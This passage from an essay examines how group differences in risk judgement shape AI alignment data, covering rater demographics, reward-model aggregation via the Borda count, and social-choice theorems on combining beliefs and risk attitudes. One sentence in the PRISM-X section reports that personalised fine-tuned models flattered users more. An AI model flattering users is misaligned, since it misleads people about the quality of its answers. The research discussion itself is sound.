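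The inspector's verdict brings the towns slightly closer on safety itself, raising Northside's estimate from 80% to 90% and Southside's from 20% to 37%. The towns would move in opposite directions, as the readers did on nanotechnology, only if they disagreed about what the evidence means. Suppose Southside believes that the health service publishes such a verdict 80% of the time when a system is faulty and the service has something to hide, but only 40% of the time when the system is sound. The verdict would then lower Southside's estimate from 20% to 11%. This may be a reasonable inference, given what the service did before.

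Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, explain why random assignment doesn't separate the influence of people's political group from that of their prior beliefs. Researchers can decide at random whether a liberal reads evidence for or against gun control, but this changes both whether the evidence suits the liberal's political group and whether it agrees with what the liberal already believed about guns. Either could affect the liberal's answer.

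Hiring an independent inspector could help if Southside distrusts the current one because she works for the health service, but it would achieve little if residents would reject any verdict that made Northside look right.

### Motivated numeracy

One way to reduce the problem is to give people a question with a correct answer. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) did this in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, which first appeared as a working paper in 2013. They showed 1,111 Americans the results of an invented study and asked what the results meant. Some people saw a trial of a skin cream, with numbers like these:

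| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The largest number, 223, makes the cream look effective. But 75% of the people who used it improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so in this version the cream did more harm than good. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as counts of cities that had or had not banned concealed handguns, and where crime had gone up or down. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half the people, which reversed the right answer.

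People who scored well on a test of numerical skill usually did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem, their skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Liberals and conservatives with strong numerical skills therefore disagreed more than those with weak ones. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their reasoning ability to protect their group's position, and that teaching them to understand evidence better could make such disputes worse.

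That conclusion has not held up well. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) did not confirm that numerate people were more biased. (In a preregistered study, researchers publish their planned analysis before collecting the data, so they can't choose the analysis that gives the most striking result.) Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*, which used a large sample chosen to represent American adults.

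The objection about prior beliefs also applies to the original design. Most people check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. Someone who believes that handgun bans reduce crime might accept a table that appears to support this, and work through the percentages only when it doesn't. They would then make mistakes that favour their politics, even with no wish to defend a group.

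In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand ran three studies that measured people's prior beliefs about the facts and controlled for them statistically. Political identity still affected how people judged evidence, so those beliefs did not explain the whole effect. More sophisticated thinkers were more influenced by their prior beliefs than others were, but no more influenced by their political identity. No list of questions can measure every relevant belief, however, so an unmeasured one could still account for some of the effect of identity.

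The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment that removed the effect of prior beliefs. In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), people answered factual questions on political topics with a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true figure was higher or lower than their answer, from a source that either always told the truth or always lied. Since they had considered both directions equally likely, neither message gave them a reason to trust the source more. Yet they tended to put more trust in messages that favoured their political side. This is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, but it does not show how much of the difference between cultural groups in earlier experiments came from it.

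### Matching the experiments to the five sources

The towns' disagreement had five possible sources: probability, what counts as harm, risk attitude, exposure and trust. Few of the experiments isolate any one of them.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Source of disagreement it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gambles for money | The prizes or the odds, both known | Risk attitude, at least about money |
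| AI and job gains | The probability of a net gain | Risk attitude and exposure together |
| Nanotechnology | Whether people read about risks and benefits | No single source: readers could differ over probability, harm or trust |
| Invented scientists | The scientist's conclusion | Trust, mixed with beliefs about probability |
| HPV vaccine | Who appeared to make each argument | Trust |
| Motivated numeracy | Whether the data suited people's politics | Probability, specifically how people read data about it |

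None of these experiments separately tested whether groups differ in what they count as harm. Researchers could test this by telling residents of both towns exactly how many illnesses the symptom checker would miss, then varying whether patients could still talk to a doctor. If keeping that option raised support more in Southside than in Northside, the towns would differ in how much they value contact with a doctor.

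The worldview experiments were about nanotechnology, climate change, nuclear waste, guns and vaccines, so applying them to AI requires some guesswork. Nanotechnology is probably the closest comparison, because people had few fixed opinions about it. If residents respond to the symptom checker the same way, a balanced leaflet from the health service could increase the disagreement between the two towns, and the HPV experiment suggests that the leaflet's effect would depend on whose name was on it.

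## What happens to group differences in alignment training data

Companies that train chatbots rely partly on raters, people paid to compare or grade a model's answers. Group differences in risk judgement can affect the model through these ratings, or they can be lost before they reach it.

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) describes three choices that affect the outcome: whose views count ("standing"), how designers find out what those views are ("measurement"), and how they combine them ("aggregation"). Baum argues that designers can't leave these choices to the AI, because society has no single overall view for it to discover. The health service makes one of these choices, perhaps without noticing, if it polls only Northside, asks only about missed illnesses, or lets a bare majority decide.

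### Who the raters are

Outsiders know little about the raters whose judgments are used to train commercial models. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) describes the groups whose data shape these models as varied and often undocumented.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares three public datasets. In HH, a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic, 115 people made 169,352 choices, and the published data don't show who made which. A representative sample of that size would include about six people from a group that makes up 5% of the population, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the HH raters were not representative.

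The other two datasets are PRISM, with 1,500 raters, and Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment, with 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country. PRISM paid £9 an hour and recruited only English speakers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that its raters are disproportionately white, Western and educated. About 84% had used a language model, directly or inside another product, by late 2023, so the raters as a group may have been less worried about AI than the public, as frequent users were in the American surveys.

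### Conversations that some groups call unsafe

Safety datasets typically have three to five raters per conversation, too few to separate a group difference from chance. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has far more for each of its 1,340 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. One pool of 123 American raters each judged the same 350 conversations, and the dataset keeps ratings from the 104 who seemed to have worked carefully. A separate pool of 173 raters in the United States and India judged the other 990, with 60 to 70 raters per conversation.

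Raters answered 16 questions about each of the 350 conversations, covering harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A "yes" to any of them made the rating "unsafe". An unsafe rating therefore covers more than perceived risk, since a rater might find an answer offensive without expecting it to hurt anyone.

In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. If a company labeled the conversation by majority vote of three raters, an all-white panel would call it unsafe about 30% of the time and an all-Black panel about 78% of the time.

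Few conversations are likely to divide raters so neatly. Homan and colleagues analysed the ratings of 252 people across both sets, allowing for some raters being stricter and some conversations being worse. Race and gender had no clear effect separately, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to see a problem, while East Asian women were less than half as likely as white men to call a conversation unsafe. White men were therefore not the least worried group here, although they had been in the hazard surveys. The sample had only 24 East Asian raters of both sexes, so the exact size of the gap between East Asian women and white men is uncertain. Age also had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about whether older or younger raters were stricter.

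Demographic characteristics are a limited guide to any one person's rating. Race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection together accounted for 28% of the variation in ratings, or 30% when race was allowed to interact with the others. Phase made the largest difference, partly because the last phase deliberately included more unsafe conversations, so demographics alone probably account for well under 28%. Adding who rated which conversation raised the total to 60%.

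The company's safety expert and the majority of raters also reached different verdicts on 34% of the 350 conversations. In most of these cases, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe".

### Images that some groups find harmful

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of AI-generated images, called DIVE. Rastogi and colleagues recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. The raters judged 1,000 images together with the prompts that produced them. Rastogi and colleagues chose images on which earlier raters had disagreed, and each image received ratings from 20 to 30 of the groups. Raters scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

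The table shows the chance that the first person gives the higher harm score, with 50% meaning no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to oneself | Harm to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A woman and a man | 55% | 52% |
| A Black rater and a white rater | 57% | 53% |
| A Gen Z rater and a Gen X rater | 50.3% | 50.2% |

The gap between Black and white raters was the largest between any two ethnic groups. The gender gap was about as large as the one economists have found with the Holt and Laury gambles. Both gaps narrowed when raters judged the effect on others, which suggests that part of the difference lies in what people personally find hurtful.

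Overall agreement between raters was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Women agreed with one another only slightly more than they agreed with men. Young Black raters were the most cohesive group, agreeing with one another about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else.

Even small average gaps can change which images a company blocks. When Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, Black, Latino and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 images for bias that panels drawn from everyone else would probably pass. That is about 6% of the 450 images in this category. Trained policy raters and two automatic safety filters also missed many of the biased images that the diverse raters considered harmful. But in DICES the expert was stricter than the crowd, so a more diverse panel doesn't always produce a stricter standard.

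### Answers that raters never see

PRISM and Community Alignment asked which answers people preferred, so they are less informative about danger, but they cover more countries. PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries and held 8,011 conversations, many about controversial subjects, with 21 language models. One model fell seven places in the rankings when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants in Asia, and another rose seven places when they counted only those in Africa. In the American sample, even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time.

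The researchers also tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people at random, found the model those people rated highest, and measured how much the rest of the sample liked it. The American sample as a whole liked models chosen by American men less than models chosen by a representative group. Models chosen by white Americans seemed to do slightly better on average across the whole sample, so a developer who checked only that average would have preferred the all-white panel, even though nonwhite participants liked its choices less.

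Even a representative panel can only choose between the answers it sees. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries, offering them answers that expressed different values, such as religious or secular advice about grief. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all favoured secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

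Developers usually sample several answers from a model for raters to choose between. When Zhang and colleagues did this, only 15% of sets of four included an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% included one emphasising security. Asking a model for four answers that represent diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Models fine-tuned on the more varied sets learned to express a chosen value, beating the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, while models trained on the usual sets did little better than chance.

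The same thing could happen with judgements of risk. If every sampled answer about the symptom checker recommends releasing it, raters from Southside can only choose the most cautious of those answers.

### How disagreement becomes one score

The standard method of preference learning has three steps:

1. A model writes two or more answers to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices.
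3. The developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The second step uses a formula that links scores to choices:

chance that raters choose A over B = e^score(A) ÷ (e^score(A) + e^score(B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance.

The formula assumes that all raters share one scale and sometimes make mistakes. If 65% of people choose A and 35% choose B, the reward model learns that A is moderately better. It would learn the same thing from one indecisive person who chose A 65% of the time. HH and PRISM have only one rater per prompt, so disagreement between groups appears only as inconsistent choices on similar prompts.

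*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. It proves that when there is hidden context, the reward model ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating each of the others.

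This is because the best-fitting scores predict the same total number of wins for each answer, across all its opponents, as it actually had. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer with the most actual wins must have the highest score.

### How a refusal can decide between two other answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot a medical question, and raters compare three replies: a bold answer, the same answer with a warning, and a refusal. Of the raters, 65% prefer them in that order. The other 35% rank the answer with the warning first, the refusal second, and the bold answer last.

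| | Wins against the bold answer | Wins against the answer with a warning | Wins against the refusal | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold answer | – | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Answer with a warning | 35% | – | 100% | 67.5% |
| Refusal | 35% | 0% | – | 17.5% |

The answer with a warning gets the highest score, although 65% of raters prefer the bold answer to it. The bold answer would also beat the refusal by 65% to 35%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of research on learned voting rules, notes that the Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other option head to head.

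Without the refusal, the bold answer would have won. No rater ranked the refusal first, but it changed the result because everyone prefers the warning to the refusal, while only 65% prefer the bold answer to the refusal. Fitting the formula to these figures gives scores of about 1.59 for the warning, 1.51 for the bold answer and 0 for the refusal. The reward model would predict that raters choose the bold answer over the warning 48% of the time, although the actual figure is 65%.

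A health service might well prefer the warning as a compromise, since it is everyone's first or second choice, while a third of raters like the bold answer least. But the warning won because a refusal happened to be among the options, not because the minority's concern was given weight. The options come from a model that may refuse often or rarely.

The rule also rewards insincere answers, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Suppose the minority actually prefers the bold answer to a refusal. If they say so, the bold answer averages 82.5% and wins. But they can make the warning win by pretending to prefer the refusal.

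The proof assumes unlimited data and that raters compare every pair of answers equally often. If they compared the bold answer with the warning far more often than they compared either with the refusal, the majority's favourite would win. Real chatbots can also give a vast range of answers, and their training data change as they improve. The theorem idealises preference learning, but it shows that even perfect data would not make the method neutral between groups.

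### What the score leaves out

A choice between two answers doesn't record how much the rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, federal aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less.

Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grants, while the other 20% each gain 20 points. The average effect is (0.8 × −1) + (0.2 × 20) = +3.2, so mentioning the grants does more good than harm, but a response that mentions them wins only 20% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous if the people with the most extreme views are wrong.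 Even if we measured how strong people's preferences are, we would still have to combine them, and when people differ about both probabilities and values, impossibility results apply even to simple averaging.

The grant example also involves exposure. The students who need the money have the most to lose from the chatbot's silence, but the reward model has no information about who they are. In DIVE, raters answer a separate question about harm to themselves, which partly addresses this problem. But an image that a rater correctly judges harmless to herself may still harm the people it depicts.

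Standard preference learning also leaves out raters' reasons, even when a dataset includes them. Two raters may both prefer the warning, one because she thinks the medical advice is probably wrong and the other because he doesn't trust the company, but the reward model treats their choices as identical. Among the datasets that do collect reasons, Community Alignment has raters' explanations for 44% of comparisons, and DIVE has 5,372 written comments.

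### Methods that keep the differences

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, with wider ranges for more controversial answers. They tested it on the HH dataset, where some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. When the researchers compared answers by the bottom of the new model's ranges, this fell to 13%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68% to 66%.

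Judging an answer by its worst plausible score gives a near-veto to the people who object to it most. In the medical example, the bold answer would probably lose even if none of the options were a refusal. A near-veto may be sensible for instructions on making a weapon, but it would also let a small group block harmless answers it dislikes.

Other methods try to reproduce the whole spread of opinion in a population. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to simulate the population. For a question about vaccines, the model might select religion and education as relevant characteristics, along with age and gender. It builds groups from every combination of these characteristics, discards the implausible ones, and writes several different perspectives for each remaining group. The method then generates an answer from each perspective and averages the answers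 within groups and then across them.

Wu and colleagues compared the predictions with real surveys from 131 countries, using an error measure that is 0 for a perfect match. With the largest of the four language models they tried, the new method's error was 0.276. The error was 0.337 for Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that trains a separate model for each broad community, and 0.408 when they only told the model which country to represent. Across all four models and two sets of questions, the new method's error was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than Modular Pluralism's.

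Counting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by their share of the population, which gave an error of 0.284 with the same model. This is weak evidence for giving small groups more say, because predictions were less accurate for the larger groups and reducing their weight therefore reduced the error. A better model of the large groups might reverse the result.

Wang and colleagues avoid demographic groups. Their system creates many artificial respondents with varied traits, then uses real answers to some survey questions to decide how much weight to give each one. On unseen questions from 14 American surveys, its average squared error was 0.014. If that average covers each answer option separately, the system's estimates of the share of people giving an answer were typically off by about 12 percentage points. Errors this large could easily hide the seven-point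 gap between men and women in Pew's 2026 survey. The system also reconstructs only the population's overall answers, so it would not show which groups disagreed.

One way to preserve differences is to train a model on each person's own choices. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to compare four models blind. Participants clearly preferred a model fine-tuned on their own earlier choices to an unmodified one, but only slightly preferred it to one fine-tuned on everyone's choices together. Much of the benefit therefore came from training on a diverse group. Both fine-tuned models also flattered users more, which people rewarded during a short conversation. Stronger personalisation may still be possible, because the base model was small and each person had supplied limited data.

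### Stereotypes in demographic personas

A common objection to methods like Wu and colleagues' is that a model asked to speak for a group will repeat stereotypes about it. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can respond strongly to a demographic label while exaggerating differences that real people don't show. For example, a persona of a Black rater that always called the lynching conversation unsafe would misrepresent 30% of the Black raters, and a persona of a white rater that always called it safe would misrepresent at least 36% of the white raters.

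Wu and colleagues say that their personas do not stand for every member of a group, so they generate several perspectives for each group. They also report that the method remained more accurate when they checked its predictions for subgroups. But the same language model writes all the perspectives, so a group may end up with several stereotypes instead of one, even if predictions are more accurate on average.

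Direct comparisons with real people are less encouraging. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small language model to rate the DIVE images from the viewpoint of particular groups. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.23 with those of the real groups, compared with 0.02 when the prompt didn't mention demographics. The correlation was similar for every group, so naming a group in the prompt may have just made the model better at judging harm in general. Naming the wrong group would test this. In PRISM-X, researchers had GPT-4o, an older model, simulate each participant. It ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real participants did overall, but it predicted individual choices poorly, and the simulated users were much more alike than the real ones.

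The objection is weaker when developers use demographics to recruit raters and check results, because real people supply the judgements. Homan and colleagues recommend recording raters' demographics and, when money is short, having more people rate each conversation even if each person rates fewer. A developer who knows which rater gave each rating can check whether one group's objections are missing from the final labels, without asking a model to guess what that group thinks.

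## The theory of aggregating beliefs and risk attitudes

Standard preference learning combines people's choices using something close to a Borda count. It does not record how likely each person thought a harm was, or how much uncertainty they would accept. A developer who knew both would still need a rule for combining them across people. Economists and philosophers have studied such rules since the 1950s, and have proved that some plausible principles, such as never choosing what everybody opposes, conflict with other principles once people differ in their beliefs or risk attitudes.

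### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved the central result in 1955. It concerns a "social observer", meaning any person or institution that has to choose for everyone, such as the health service. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out its assumptions:

- Each person's preferences between gambles fit expected utility theory.
- The observer's preferences fit it too.
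- The observer respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the observer. If some people prefer one option and nobody prefers the other, the observer prefers it as well.

A person fits expected utility theory if we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. This requires her preferences to be consistent. For instance, if she prefers gamble A to gamble B, she must also prefer a coin flip between A and a holiday to a coin flip between B and the same holiday. The *ex ante Pareto* principle requires the observer to respect unanimous preferences between uncertain options.

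Harsanyi proved that an observer who meets all these conditions must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

social value = (weight 1 × person 1's utility) + (weight 2 × person 2's utility) + …

An example from *Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel 2024) helps show why. Two patients are equally ill. One medicine will cure one of them completely and leave the other ill, with each equally likely to be cured. Another will partly cure both. Suppose a full cure has a utility of 10, a partial cure 5 and no cure 0. Each patient expects 5 from either medicine and is indifferent, so the observer must be indifferent too. If it doesn't matter which patient gets the full cure, then curing one patient completely must be as good as partly curing both, and the observer can't treat the equal outcome as better. As Fleurbaey points out in *Assessing risky social situations*, anyone who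 wants to treat it as better has to give up either unanimity or the observer's rationality.

The theorem doesn't show that everyone's weight should be equal, or that utility measures how well off people are. Mongin and Pivato discuss someone choosing between a sure $500 and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. If she takes the sure sum, her utility must rise more with the first $500 than with the second. The second $500 might do her less good, or it might do her just as much good and she dislikes risk. Her choice fits both explanations, so the economist Amartya Sen objected that adding up such utilities is not the same as adding up welfare.

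Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) applies the theorem to AI agents that serve several people's objectives. It notes that the result fails without this assumption and suggests trying to reconcile people's probabilities first.

### Agreement based on conflicting beliefs

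Suppose releasing the symptom checker would let the health service move some doctors from one town to the other, but the service hasn't announced which town will gain them. Each town thinks it will probably gain them. The table shows each town's beliefs and how much better or worse off it would be than without the release.

| | Doctors go to Northside | Doctors go to Southside |
| --- | --- | --- |
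| Northside's estimate of the chance | 90% | 10% |
| Southside's estimate of the chance | 20% | 80% |
| Effect on Northside | +1 | −5 |
| Effect on Southside | −1 | +1 |

Northside expects to gain (0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 5) = 0.4. Southside expects to gain (0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 1) = 0.6. Both towns therefore vote for the release, and ex ante Pareto requires the health service to go ahead.

Now suppose the service averages the towns' beliefs and values instead. The average chance that the doctors go to Northside is 55%. The average effect is 0 if they do and −2 if they don't. The expected effect is (0.55 × 0) − (0.45 × 2) = −0.9, so the service should hold the system back.

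Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". The towns agree on the release only because they disagree about how likely Northside is to get the doctors. Northside gains on average only if that chance is above five in six, and Southside only if it is below one in two, so no single probability could justify both votes. Everyone would still support the release in a referendum, even though it can't raise the towns' combined welfare, because the effects add up to 0 in one case and −4 in the other.

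A cleverer formula than simple averaging would not solve the problem. Mongin proved in 1995 that if two people value outcomes differently, an observer can respect their unanimous preferences and also fit expected utility theory only if the two have identical beliefs. (The proof assumes that they agree about at least one pair of options.)

The table shows why. If the service adds up the two towns' expected gains, it multiplies each effect by the town's own probability. When the doctors go to Northside, effects on Northside count for 0.9 and effects on Southside for 0.2, so Northside's welfare counts 4.5 times as much as Southside's. When the doctors go to Southside, the figures are 0.1 and 0.8, so Northside's welfare counts an eighth as much. But an observer who fits expected utility theory has to value the same outcome equally, whatever event produced it. Giving one town a larger weight changes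 both ratios by the same factor, so they stay unequal, and the service can meet this requirement only by giving one town no weight at all.

Real people's beliefs are vaguer than "90%", but this helps only if it makes their beliefs overlap. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) discusses a theorem by Danan and colleagues about people who each consider a range of probabilities reasonable. If Northside's range were 80% to 95% and Southside's were 10% to 30%, an observer who respected unanimity would again have to ignore somebody. The paper concludes that the difficulty is more severe than the theorem suggested.

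### Limiting the unanimity principle

Most economists who accept these results respond by limiting ex ante Pareto. Metschl's *Agents in Discord* describes a proposal by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler that the observer must follow a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities. They give the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel because each is 90% sure he will win. They argue that society has no duty to respect this agreement, since the gentlemen can't both be right. They proved that an observer who follows their rule must combine people's beliefs into one probability and, separately, their values into one utility, as in the calculation that gave −0.9.

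The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a different test, in which a unanimous preference counts only if each person would keep it after adopting anyone else's probabilities. The vote for the release fails this test because Northside would expect to lose 3.8 with Southside's beliefs, and Southside would expect to lose 0.8 with Northside's.

People with different values, however, can agree without either needing the other to be wrong about the facts. Levi gives the example of a Catholic and a communist who want different things but both think that national health insurance that excludes abortion would be better than no national insurance. An observer who disregarded every agreement between people with different reasons would lose many workable compromises like this one.

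Metschl is uneasy about both proposals, because people may insist on a unanimous choice even when they know their beliefs conflict. Averaging beliefs is also a poor substitute for evidence. If the health service has already signed a contract that sends the doctors to Northside, it should use that fact and ignore the 55%.

Harsanyi thought that rational people with the same information would hold the same beliefs, so sharing information would remove the problem. Metschl replies that many decisions can't wait for that. The nanotechnology experiment also casts doubt on this, because its participants disagreed more after reading the same paragraphs. Whichever remedy an AI developer prefers, she needs to ask people separately what they expect to happen and how much they would mind it, because a dataset of choices between two policies can't show which agreements are spurious.

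### Buchak's risk function

People who agree about probabilities can still differ in their attitudes to risk. Expected utility theory allows some of these differences, but the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that it is too strict. In her theory, a rational person may give a chance more or less weight than its probability. A *risk function*, r(p), turns the probability p into that weight.

A person values a gamble by starting with the value of its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. An even chance of 10 or 0 is therefore worth 0 + r(0.5) × 10. Because these numbers already measure how good each outcome is for her, diminishing benefit from additional units can't explain a preference for a sure 5 over this gamble.

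| Attitude | Risk function | Weight on a 50% chance | Value of an even chance of 10 or 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | r(p) = p | 0.5 | 5 |
| Cautious | r(p) = p² | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Bold | r(p) = √p | 0.71 | 7.1 |

The same method works for gambles with more outcomes. Suppose 0, 4 and 10 are equally likely. The chance of getting at least 4 is two-thirds, and the chance of getting 10 is one-third. The cautious person values the gamble at 0 + (4/9 × 4) + (1/9 × 6) = 2.4, although its average is 4.7.

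Defenders of expected utility theory regard such preferences as irrational. Ittay Nissan-Rozen, in *Weighing and Aggregating Reasons under Uncertainty*, thinks this criticism is weaker when we measure what matters to people in fixed units, such as years of life. A patient who had to be risk-neutral about years of life could not prefer 25 more years for certain to an even chance of 50 or none.

### Blessenohl's dilemma

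The philosopher Simon Blessenohl showed in 2020 that different risk attitudes can create a conflict even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. As *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (Cibinel, 2022) summarizes it, we sometimes have to choose either an option that everyone likes less than another available option or one that is sure to turn out worse than another.

Suppose the health service can afford an AI system for only one of two towns, Northside and Southside, and the other will keep its doctors. Everyone in Northside is bold and everyone in Southside is cautious, with the risk functions in the table above. They all agree that the system has an even chance of working. The town that gets it will have a welfare of 10 if the system works and 0 if it fails. Keeping the doctors guarantees a welfare of 6 in Northside, which has a hospital, and 4 in Southside, which doesn't.

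| | If the system works | If the system fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Option X: system in Northside, doctors in Southside | Northside 10, Southside 4 (total 14) | Northside 0, Southside 4 (total 4) |
| Option Y: doctors in Northside, system in Southside | Northside 6, Southside 10 (total 16) | Northside 6, Southside 0 (total 6) |

Northside values the gamble at 7.1, so it prefers X, which gives it the gamble, to Y, which gives it a sure 6. Southside values the gamble at only 2.5, so it prefers the sure 4 it gets under X. Ex ante Pareto therefore favours X. But Y's total is 2 higher whether or not the system works, because Y puts the system where the existing service is weaker. *Statewise dominance*, the principle that an option is better if its outcome is better however events turn out, therefore favours Y.

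The conflict remains even if we reject adding up welfare. If the system works, X leaves one town at 10 and the other at 4, while Y leaves one at 10 and the other at 6. If it fails, X leaves one at 4 and the other at 0, while Y leaves one at 6 and the other at 0. Anyone who thinks that more welfare is better and that it doesn't matter which town gets it should prefer Y's outcome in both cases.

Mathematically, the problem resembles spurious unanimity. Southside and Northside agree about the system's chances of success, but Southside gives success a weight of 0.25 and Northside gives it 0.71, just as if they disagreed. Because they agree, restricting unanimity to cases where people share beliefs doesn't help here.

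### Equality and shared caution

An egalitarian might still object to Y, because 6 and 0 is a more unequal outcome than 4 and 0. This objection does not apply to Nissan-Rozen's example, which has two equally likely states and two patients.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution A | Patient 1 gets 0, patient 2 gets 2.7 | Patient 1 gets 7, patient 2 gets 2.7 |
| Distribution B | Both get 1.9 | Both get 4.9 |

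Patient 1 is risk-neutral and values A at 3.5 and B at 3.4. Patient 2 is cautious, with r(p) = p², and values A at 2.7 and B at 1.9 + (0.25 × 3) = 2.65. Both patients prefer A, even though B has a higher total in each state and divides it equally between them.

Nissan-Rozen concludes that we can't accept all three of these claims: an option is better if it has more welfare, more equally shared, in every state; an option is better overall if it is better for each person; and people may reasonably depart from neutrality about risk. Ruling out extreme attitudes would not be enough to avoid the conflict, because we can build a similar example whenever one patient is neutral and the other gives two equally likely states even slightly different weights.

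The trilemma does not arise when everyone has the same cautious risk function, though it can when everyone is equally bold. But *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (Nebel 2020) shows that even shared caution creates a problem for an observer who also gives extra weight to whoever is worse off. Nebel's example again has two equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
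| Prospect C | Cat 32, Dan 32 | Cat 56, Dan 24 |
| Prospect D | Cat 32, Dan 28 | Cat 60, Dan 32 |

D is better for both people, because Cat has an even chance of 32 or 60 instead of 32 or 56, and Dan has an even chance of 28 or 32 instead of 24 or 32. If the observer gives the worse-off person three-quarters of the weight, C scores 32 in both states, while D scores 29 in state 1 and 39 in state 2. If the observer also gives the worse state three-quarters of the weight, D is worth (0.75 × 29) + (0.25 × 39) = 31.5, which is less than C's 32. The observer therefore chooses C, avoiding a spread in the social score but leaving both people with a worse gamble.

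### Giving up unanimity or dominance

The health service could choose Y and overrule both towns. The best argument for this is that anyone who knew whether the system would work would choose Y in either case, so the service already knows what it would do with full information. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have defended reasoning of this kind. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) raises another concern about unanimity, that it stops someone who acts for society from being more careful than individuals are for themselves. Whether institutions should be more careful is a separate dispute. Mogensen, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, describes the view that we should defer to other people's risk attitudes when we know them and otherwise be cautious, but disputes that this view requires caution in decisions that mainly affect future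 people.

The drawback of choosing Y is that the service can't justify it by pointing to a mistake the towns have made. Cibinel defends ex ante Pareto only for cases where everyone has the same evidence and beliefs, knows what is good for them and is rational. The towns could meet all these conditions, and by choosing Y the service would still be telling them that it knows better than they do how much risk they should want.

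If the service chooses X instead, it gives up statewise dominance and has trouble with new information. Suppose it could run a free trial that would show for certain whether the system works. It prefers X before the trial, but if it compares totals once the uncertainty is gone, it will prefer Y whatever the result. To stick with X, it would have to refuse the trial or promise to ignore it.

A weaker theory of rational choice for the observer would avoid this problem only if it also abandoned dominance. In *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) proved that dominance principles, together with a few other assumptions, require the observer to maximise an expected value.

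### Letting risk attitudes change the value of outcomes

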